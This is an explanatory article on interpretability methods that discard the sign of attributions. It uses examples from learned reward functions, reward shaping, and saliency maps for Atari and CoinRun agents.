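# Interpretability methods that report magnitude but discard the direction of influence

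## What an importance score loses when it has no sign

Attribution methods explain the output of a trained machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input, feature or internal component for its part in that output. These may be pixels in an image classifier, or words or patterns of activations in a language model. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer. Formal definitions give each attribution a plus or minus sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector of signed contributions, one per feature. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), attributions are usually displayed as a heat map, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it. Many tools,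 however, report only size. An unsigned score can rank features by importance, but it doesn't show whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

That gap matters most when the output itself rates something as good or bad, as it does in systems that learn their objective from data. A reward function assigns points to situations or actions, and researchers can infer one from examples of behaviour. A reward model is a network trained on human choices between responses to give each response a single score; developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well. A value function is an agent's estimate of the total future reward it will collect from its present situation. In all three, the sign on a feature shows whether the system favours or penalises it. One reward function learned in a gridworld penalised the sight of the goal, and an unsigned score cannot distinguish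 it from a function that rewards that sight.

### Two rewards with identical importance scores

Suppose two reward models score a response using only two features, how helpful it is and whether it refuses the request (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise).

Reward A = 1.0 × helpfulness + 0.8 × refusal

Reward B = 1.0 × helpfulness − 0.8 × refusal

Given two equally helpful responses, one of which is a refusal, A scores the refusal 0.8 higher than the other response and B scores it 0.8 lower. Training a language model on A's scores would push it towards refusing, while training it on B's would push it away from refusing, including when a user wants help with something dangerous.

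The gradient of each reward contains a slope for each feature, which is how fast the output changes with that feature. The slopes are 1.0 and 0.8 for A, and 1.0 and −0.8 for B. Both models have the same absolute values, 1.0 and 0.8.

Permutation importance also gives the two models the same score, without using gradients. The analyst shuffles one feature across the dataset, so that each response keeps its own helpfulness but takes another response's refusal value, and then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the score as the ratio of the expected error after shuffling to the error before. If the target is the model's own original output, the error before shuffling is zero, so the analyst has to use the difference instead. Shuffling changes Reward A's output by 0.8 times the gap between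 the new refusal value and the true one. The average squared gap between two independent draws is twice the variance, so the expected squared error rises by 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 times the variance of refusal. Reward B's coefficient is −0.8, which also squares to 0.64, so its error rises by the same amount. If half the responses are refusals, the variance is 0.25 and both models score 0.32.

When the target is human ratings, the score carries some information about whether the model agrees with the raters. For a linear model with uncorrelated features, the formula that Fisher and colleagues derive contains the product of the model's coefficient and the covariance between the feature and the rating. The ratio rises above 1 when the two signs match, and it can fall below 1 when the model treats a feature as good and the raters treat it as bad. However, the score is still the same for Reward A, fitted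 to raters who like refusals, and Reward B, fitted to raters who dislike them. An auditor who already knew what the raters preferred could work out the direction of influence from the score.

### How methods lose the sign

Taking absolute values is the most visible way to discard the sign. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-gradient heat maps out of their comparison because the absolute value "prevents the detection of positive and negative evidence". Squaring has the same effect, and it can occur inside a method whose final scores are still signed. Some techniques move the input in small steps from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and divide each step's change in output among the features. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier method that gives each feature a fraction of the change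 in proportion to its squared gradient, and proposes a smoother version. In both methods, these fractions are never negative.

When both features in Reward B move from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0 to 0.2. The squared-gradient rule gives refusal 0.64/1.64 of that rise, or about +0.08, although refusal lowered the reward by 0.8. The score takes its sign from the total change along the path, not from refusal's own effect. At any setting, the smoother version would also give refusal a positive score here.

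Scores based on variance or accuracy never include the direction of influence in the first place. One common variance-based measure is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear if the analyst learned the true value of a feature, and 0.8 × refusal varies exactly as much as −0.8 × refusal. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes effect methods, which indicate direction and magnitude, from importance methods, which measure a feature's share of the model's performance or variance. The paper also describes a simulation in which a model overfitted to 20 features of pure noise. Permutation importance on fresh data rated all 20 as irrelevant because none of them helped prediction, even though the model was using them. An accuracy score can therefore miss a feature that a reward model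 responds to, as well as omit the direction of a feature's influence.

Clipping keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for image networks, does this in its last step. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that this is because only the parts of the image that contribute to the chosen class are of interest. Clipping causes a different mistake from taking absolute values, because it makes a penalty look like no effect. The clipped slopes for refusal would be 0.8 under Reward A and 0 under Reward B.

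Many neural networks use rectified linear units, whose activation is never negative. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) points out that such a unit can influence the prediction in either direction, although people often read a strong activation as support for the output.

Finally, some methods find an axis without establishing which end is which. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. The variance along a direction v equals the variance along −v, so the software may return either. If refusals sit at one end of the line and compliant answers at the other, someone has to check labelled examples to learn which end is refusal, and run a further test to learn which end gets higher reward.

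### Cancellation, ranking and the Morris method

Dropping the sign can be reasonable, since many users only want a ranking, and a ranking needs only size. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, takes absolute values before it orders the features for removal, because with raw values a strongly negative feature would rank below one that has no effect. It also ignores the sign of the resulting change in prediction, on the grounds that the sign is less significant for a scalar output than in classification. That may be fair for many regression tasks, but the reasoning fails for rewards, which are also scalars.

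Another motive for discarding the sign is stability. Myana and colleagues report that, on image classifiers, their squared-gradient weighting produced attributions that were on average about 47 times more stable under small input changes than those from the next-best method.

The most serious reason to drop the sign is that a feature that raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) uses the usual compromise. It gives signed explanations for single cases and averages their absolute values to score a feature's importance across a whole dataset.

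Sensitivity analysis, the study of how computer models respond to their inputs, has a cheap remedy. In a screening method that Morris published in 1991, the analyst changes one input at a time by a step Δ and divides the change in output by the step:

dᵢ(x) = [y(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − y(x)] / Δ

The analyst repeats this from many starting points and takes the mean and standard deviation of the results. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, warned that effects of opposite sign can cancel, giving an important input a low mean. They proposed averaging the absolute effects instead, which ranks inputs reliably but loses the sign. They advised reading the two averages together, since both come from the same model runs.

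A third reward shows why it helps to report both numbers. Suppose Reward C adds 0.8 for refusing a harmful request and subtracts 0.8 for refusing a harmless one, and the test set contains equal numbers of each.

| | Effect of refusing | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | +0.8 on every request | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward B | −0.8 on every request | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward C | +0.8 if harmful, −0.8 if harmless | 0 | 0.8 |

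When the mean effect and the mean absolute effect have the same size, the effect has the same sign on every request. If the mean effect is near zero but the mean absolute effect is large, the sign depends on something else. The mean effect alone would make refusal look irrelevant to Reward C, arguably the reward a developer would want, and the mean absolute effect alone would make all three rewards look alike. Even with both averages, the analyst has to split the data to find out which requests get which sign.

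*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of how much effects of equal magnitude can differ. It compares a model's scores on two inputs that differ in one factor, such as an image's background, while gradually revealing both. It counts differences in the same direction as the final one as evidence and differences in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, it counts all the differences along the way as fragility. The three parts add up to the ordinary magnitude. In a controlled test on 30 models, some of which had learned an effect that reversed when the wall behind an object changed, the rate at which predicted labels swapped had a correlation of 0.961 with contradiction and −0.036 with ordinary magnitude.

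You then audited 72 image classifiers and collected 8,289 comparisons between cases whose magnitudes differed by at most 5%. The largest of the three parts matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, against 35.0% for magnitude alone. Magnitude alone did about as well as guessing among three categories because the matching had removed nearly all the information in the magnitudes. For that reason, and because fragility is not a matter of sign, the gap between the two percentages does not estimate how often an unsigned score would mislead an auditor.

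### Four meanings of direction

Even a signed score is ambiguous, because "this feature raises the reward" can mean at least four things. One example is the reward r(x) = 4x − x², where x might be the length of an answer in paragraphs. The reward rises to 4 at x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 4. The answer being examined has x = 3, so its reward is 3.

| Meaning | Definition | Result at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
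| Slope | Change in output per unit for a slight increase from the present value | 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 |
| Contribution | Share of the difference between the present output and the output at a baseline | r(3) − r(0) = +3 |
| Association | Whether the feature goes with higher or lower outputs in a dataset | Positive if all answers lie between 0 and 2, negative if all lie between 2 and 4 |
| Intervention effect | Change in output after someone alters the feature and runs the model again | +1 for cutting to 2, −3 for extending to 4, −3 for cutting to 0 |

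These results are all correct. Length contributed three points to this answer's score compared with an empty answer, but the slope is negative, so a slightly longer answer would score lower. The contribution explains a score already given, while predicting what further training would encourage requires the slope or an intervention of realistic size.

Slope and contribution can disagree even in a linear model, where the slope is the feature's coefficient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes the coefficient, which describes the effect of a slight change, from the coefficient times the feature's value, which is the net contribution. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a gradient alone cannot give the sign of the contribution if the feature can be negative. Analysts often rescale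 features so that the average is zero, which makes every below-average value negative. A rescaled refusal feature at −1 would then contribute −0.8 to Reward A, while its coefficient stayed at +0.8. A feature at exactly zero would contribute nothing, however large its coefficient. For this reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) advises against using the size of contributions in a single case to decide which of two features matters more.

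Contributions also depend on the baseline, and changing the baseline can change their sign. In the example, the contribution of length is 3 − 4 = −1 when the baseline is 2 paragraphs instead of 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, is a standard way to compute contributions in a neural network. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the contribution of feature i is

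IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies it by the change in that feature. In the length example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 1, so the contribution is 1 × 3 = +3. The contributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the averaging with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is 0, but averaging from a baseline of 0 still gives a contribution of 1.

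Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common measure that several existing attribution methods approximate. With d features in a set N,

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when feature i is added, and averaging over all possible orders. For Reward B with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give +1.0 for helpfulness and −0.8 for refusal. When features interact, the two methods can split the same total differently. If the output is the smaller of two inputs and the inputs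 move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole rise of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each.

Shapley values also require a decision about how to represent an absent feature. One option is to replace it with baseline values regardless of the other features, which is an intervention on the model's input. The other is to average over cases that share the features still present, which lets associations in the data affect the score. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute between researchers who object that the second option confuses association with causation and those who object that the first tests the model on inputs that never occur. The choice can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose that refusals in some dataset are on average one point more helpful than other responses, perhaps because most of the requests are dangerous.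 Under Reward B, refusals score 0.2 higher on average, even though refusing itself lowers each score by 0.8.

The same distinctions apply to tools for studying a network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations are associated with the property, but not whether the model uses it or in which direction it affects the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that decomposes activations into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. In the usual designs, a feature's activation is zero or positive, so its strength shows that the feature is present but not which way it pushes the output.

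In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Readers can interpret the sign of that change only if the report states which run supplied the activation and which output was subtracted from which. Moving an activation from a refusing run into a complying one will often change the output in the opposite direction from doing the reverse. Occlusion, a simpler method in which the analyst sets an input to zero, also depends on the order of subtraction. Ancona and colleagues subtract the altered output from the original, so a positive score marks a feature whose removal lowers the output.

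## A learned reward function that penalised the sight of the goal

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied reward functions directly instead of judging them by the agents that train on them. When such an agent fails, it is often unclear whether the reward function was wrong or the agent learned badly from a good one. In one experiment, a map of gradient magnitudes showed that a reward network depended on an unexpected part of its input. The researchers had to make a few inputs by hand to find out that the network penalised visible goals.

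The experiment used a gridworld, a simulated environment of square cells in which an agent moves towards a goal. Each observation is an 11 × 11 greyscale image of the agent and a goal block. At the start of each episode, the environment places the block at random in either the top left or the bottom right. The environment's code calculates the reward by comparing two successive frames, s and s′. The reward is 1 if the agent in s′ covers a goal block that was visible in s, and 0 otherwise.

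Michaud and colleagues recorded an expert agent in this environment and used regression to train a network to predict the true reward from each pair of frames. Learning from true rewards should be easier than learning from human choices, which are noisy and often biased. The network's outputs closely matched the true rewards on transitions from this environment.

### What the gradient map left open

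Michaud and colleagues then calculated the slope of the predicted reward with respect to every pixel in both frames, and plotted the magnitudes for six transitions. The magnitudes were far larger in s′ than in s. The true rule depends on s to show where the goal was, so the network had to be using a different rule.

A network that depends only on the later frame could predict this expert's rewards in at least two ways. It could reward the agent for standing in either of the two goal positions, because an expert has little reason to visit the empty one. Alternatively, it could output 1 by default and penalise the sight of a goal block by withholding the reward, because the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it. Either rule could produce large gradients around the goal positions in s′, so the map did not show which one the network had learned.

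Signed slopes would have helped, but they would not have been enough. In a greyscale image, a positive slope means that a lighter pixel raises the reward, so a reader would also need to know whether goal blocks are lighter or darker than the background. A slope also describes the effect of a slight change of shade, which may differ from the effect of a large change such as adding or removing a block. Michaud and colleagues tried two signed methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, but report only that these performed poorly in their setting.

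### Inputs made by hand

From the map, they guessed that the network output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. To test this, they ran the network on constructed transitions that the environment would never produce. The table combines those results with the network's outputs in the original environment and in a second one that always contains two goals.

| Transition | True reward | Network's output |
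|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere | 0 | About 0 |
| One goal, agent covers it | 1 | About 1 |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | About 0 |
| Two goals, agent covers neither | 0 | Slightly negative |
| Many goals, agent covers one | 1 | Large and negative |

The sign of these effects is easy to read because they come from interventions. Removing the goal raises the reward, and adding goals lowers it. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network gives negative reward for the presence of goal blocks, rather than positive reward for their absence.

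Their original guess had the right direction but allowed only outputs of 0 and 1, so it did not predict the negative values. The training frames never showed more than one goal, so regression had constrained the output only for zero goals and one, and the network was extrapolating beyond that. It did not subtract a fixed amount for each visible goal, since a penalty of 1 each would have given −1 with two goals in view, and the actual output was only slightly negative.

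The evidence for the reversed sign comes from three kinds of hand-made transition and one trained network. It shows what this network did, but not how often regression produces such a rule.

### Score displays in two Atari games

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest on stacks of the four latest frames. Single pixels matter little in images of this size, so they borrowed a method, developed to explain game-playing policies, that blurs one region at a time and records how much the output changes.

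In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display was the most consistently important region, because the game updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward. A network can therefore predict the reward by detecting that the score's pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates the score one step too late for this to work.

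When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. The blurring map had therefore correctly identified what each network relied on. It was a poor guide to what agents would learn, however. Michaud and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps under each condition and measured the true reward they collected:

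| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

With the learned rewards, removing the display lowered the Seaquest agent's return by 24% and the Breakout agent's by 37%, even though only the Seaquest network had depended on the display. Agents with the true reward also did worse without the display, so the learned rewards cannot explain the whole loss. Each condition has only one figure, and returns in reinforcement learning can vary a lot between training runs.

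### When a wrong reward leads to the right behaviour

The gridworld results give a stronger reason for caution about reversed signs. Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in the environment with two goals, some on the true reward and some on the network that penalised visible goals. The two groups earned almost identical true returns, as in the original environment. The true reward was 1 for covering a goal and 0 for anything else, while the network gave about 0 for covering a goal and slightly less than 0 for anything else. Covering a goal was still the best option, so the agents learned to do it.

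For this reason, Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative, because they flag important differences between reward functions but also many that don't matter. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant changes all the outputs but not the best behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely alter the numbers, but it can change what the agent does.

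Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes, now known as potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the potential of every state along the way enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of T steps, where G is the original discounted total:

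G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term goes to zero in an endless episode with bounded potentials, and in a finite one the designer sets the potential of the final states to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the change is the same for every policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the best policy stays the best in any environment. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling may lead to a worse policy.

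Shaping can reverse the sign of the reward for reaching a goal. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. If every state except the final one has a potential of 3, the reward for reaching the goal becomes 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, and the reward for any other step becomes 0 + 2.7 − 3 = −0.3.

| Behaviour | Original total | Shaped total |
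|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal on the first step | 1 | −2 |
| Reach it on the second step | 0.9 | −0.3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.1 |
| Never reach it | 0 | −0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = −3 |

The shaped reward appears to punish reaching the goal when each step is viewed on its own, but going straight there is still the best policy. An auditor who correctly found a negative sign on the goal would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the agent's behaviour.

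Comparisons between actions in the same state are safer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that shaping lowers an optimal agent's expected future reward by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action in state s, so the differences between those rewards keep their sign and size.

The gridworld network had not learned a shaped version of the true reward, because a shaped version would lead to the right behaviour in any environment. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where their network would not. In their thought experiment, an object removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. They had measured the network's output as about 1 when no goal is in view, so the network would encourage the agent to head for that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. In the original environment the problem stays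 hidden because the only way to make the goal disappear is to cover it.

One response is to remove shaping before looking at the signs. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search over potentials for an equivalent reward function that is easier to read, such as one with the smallest possible average absolute reward. The search uses absolute values, but the resulting rewards keep their signs. When they added shaping by hand to a gridworld reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards that networks had learned from preferences or demonstrations remained noisy and hard to understand after preprocessing. Jenner and Gleave took this as a sign that the networks had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

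An auditor also cannot count on a flawed reward function to produce good behaviour, even when the environment stays the same. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze rewards learned from preference comparisons and used them to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they did this 50 times for each setting. Training the original agent for longer during reward learning improved that agent but made the new agents worse. In a simpler environment with two rooms, some new agents earned almost no true reward because the reward network gave spuriously high rewards in places the original agent had seldom visited. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in the two-room environment.

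*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later reported more encouraging results. New agents trained with corrected reward functions reached near-optimal performance in three environments, although in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated with much longer training.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Making inputs by hand is slow, and someone has to guess the rule before testing it. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automated part of this work in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their program takes a stretch of an agent's behaviour, generates an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the user both, each with its average reward per step. In their example, a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves gets +2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving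 or getting close to the other lane.

The program uses six criteria to choose which pairs to show, including how similar the two paths are and how much their rewards differ. It measures that difference as an absolute value, so it can pick alternatives that score either higher or lower than the original. The user sees both rewards and can therefore still tell which path scores higher.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld of a burning building, where the agent earns 10 for each person it saves and 1 for each step using a fire extinguisher. They inferred a reward function from 1,000 expert runs and generated explanations of it. In place of human readers, they trained a second network on 800 explanations, giving it 46 features of each path, such as the average distance to the nearest person. The network then predicted the average reward of unseen paths and the difference in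 reward between the two paths in a pair.

Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, the thesis version of the study, reports correlations of at least 0.95 between predicted and actual values when the test explanations came from the same generator as the training ones. On a mixed set of 600 explanations from three generators, the correlations were much lower:

| Generator of the training explanations | Difference within a pair | Single path |
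|---|---|---|
| Tree search over possible paths | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Deviate from the original path, then follow the agent's policy | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Random actions | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The network therefore learned something general about the reward function from well-chosen comparisons, but much of the function remained unexplained. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too few examples and noise in the reward function. The test covered one reward function in one environment, and it doesn't establish whether people would learn from the explanations. It also doesn't show how often the network got the direction right, because a correlation is unaffected by a constant error, which can flip the sign of a small difference.

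Potential shaping could mislead this method too, because it compares rewards over short stretches of behaviour. In one experiment, the paths from the tree search averaged only 2.76 steps. With the shaped reward from the earlier example, a single step onto the goal would score −2 and one elsewhere −0.3, so a user would conclude that the reward function discourages reaching the goal.

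## Signed attribution for a game agent's value function

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blurring maps that Michaud and colleagues later used for Atari rewards. The original maps explained trained actor-critic agents, in which the actor scores each available action and the critic is a value function. They showed which parts of the screen each output depended on, but Greydanus and colleagues squared the effects, so a map of the critic could not show whether an object raised or lowered the critic's estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) kept the signs when explaining an agent of the same kind. Most objects' effects had the sign a player would expect, but some did not.

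### Squared changes in predicted value

To find out how much a region of the screen matters, Greydanus and colleagues blur it and run the network again. For a frame I, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that peaks at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one blurry patch. If V is the critic's predicted value, the patch's importance is

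S = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

Suppose the prediction for a frame is 0.6. If blurring a reward lowers it to 0.4, the reward's importance is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. If blurring an enemy raises it to 0.8, the enemy's importance is also 0.02. Subtracting the blurred prediction from the original, without squaring, would give +0.2 for the reward and −0.2 for the enemy, with no extra runs. Squaring also exaggerates differences in size, since a region with half the effect gets a quarter of the score.

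For the actor, the method sums the squared changes in all the action scores. Even before squaring, these changes have no single sign, because blurring a region can make one action more likely and another less likely. A signed version would need a separate map for each action. Greydanus and colleagues drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red, so the colours show which output changed but not the direction of the change.

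Some of the claims Greydanus and colleagues based on these maps depend only on the magnitude of influence. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was setting up this shot, its outputs depended on little besides its own paddle. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent.

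In another test, they added pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. The maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 11 said the agent trained with random hints had the more robust strategy. After also seeing the maps, 18 said so.

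Other claims depend on the direction of influence, which the maps didn't show. In Space Invaders, the critic's map lit up around an alien that the agent was about to hit, and Greydanus and colleagues read this as anticipation of the reward. But the map would look the same if the critic treated the alien as a threat and lowered its estimate. Their reading is plausible because the agent is rewarded for the hit, but that evidence comes from the game's rules rather than the map.

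### Tests that changed the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used importance maps of game-playing agents. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims in 11 papers that cited a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation for the behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations themselves. Blurring produces images the game would never draw, so they used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They could change the game's state, let it draw a normal frame, and make a new map. They did this with three kinds of map, including the kind made by blurring.

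The best-known explanation concerned Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball along the top. Saliency maps tend to be bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the patch faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right, so its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

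The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the display barely changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

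They also tested the impression that closer enemies look brighter. When they moved each of five enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations between distance and brightness all lay between −0.063 and 0.039.

None of these explanations was about whether an object was good or bad for the agent, so a signed map might have failed the same tests. Adding a sign fixes only one of the problems with importance maps. The experiments also show that testing an explanation properly requires changing the object in question and seeing whether the agent responds as predicted.

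### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game where the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end. The game generates a new layout for each level. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted by 0.1% per step.

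The maps by Hilton and colleagues explain the value function through a hidden layer instead of pixels. The team chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, because it responded to recognisable objects. For each frame, they applied integrated gradients to this layer, using a baseline of zero for every activation. The predicted value at this baseline was of the same order of magnitude as the average prediction. The method gave each activation a signed contribution relative to the baseline, and they described positive contributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news".

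The layer had 32 channels at each position in the image, too many to read comfortably. Hilton and colleagues reduced them to a few patterns using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simpler ones. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they split the contributions into a positive table and a negative one. A contribution of +0.03 became 0.03 in the positive table and 0 in the negative table, while −0.03 became 0 in the positive table and 0.03 in the negative table. Keeping both tables let them look for shared patterns without losing any signs, whereas clipping would have kept only the positive table.

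The researchers named each pattern by looking at the parts of game frames that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, one to enemies moving left, and one to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent. Coins usually raised the predicted value and enemies usually lowered it.

Some signs were unexpected, however. In one frame, the buzzsaw pattern had a positive contribution at one position and a negative contribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that features which usually appear together can share credit in arbitrary ways. They gave the example of the coin and the long wall that both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the predicted value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view:

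| Network | Credit for the coin | Credit for the wall | Both in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +3 | −1 | +2 |

The two networks make the same prediction whenever both objects are in view. In network B, the minus sign on the wall is correct because the wall's activation lowers the output, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to associate walls with a lower chance of success. The difference between the networks would show only in a level where one object appeared without the other.

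### Errors, failures and blinded agents

Hilton and colleagues checked in several ways whether their patterns meant what they seemed to mean. In one check, they searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted, and found two cases where the network had misidentified something on the screen. In the first, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin pattern, and the predicted value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame. In the second, the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw, and the value dropped from 94% to 85%. Both changes went in the expected direction. The second frame also contained a real buzzsaw, and most of the patterns in it had both large positive and large negative contributions, which Hilton and colleagues could not fully explain.

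Hilton and colleagues also went through a few of the agent's failures step by step. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, so it drifted too far right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it came back into view. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases show that the maps can help explain a failure, but not how often the maps do so.

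The most demanding check involved editing the network. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw pattern in the layer's activations, the matrix

P = Id − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged (Id is the identity matrix). Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network could no longer receive the pattern. They made one agent blind to buzzsaws in this way and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

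| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had almost no effect on other kinds of failure. The other edit made failures from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. It also increased failures from right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction. Neither edit made the agent completely blind. The buzzsaw edit increased buzzsaw failures only about 39% as much as making buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

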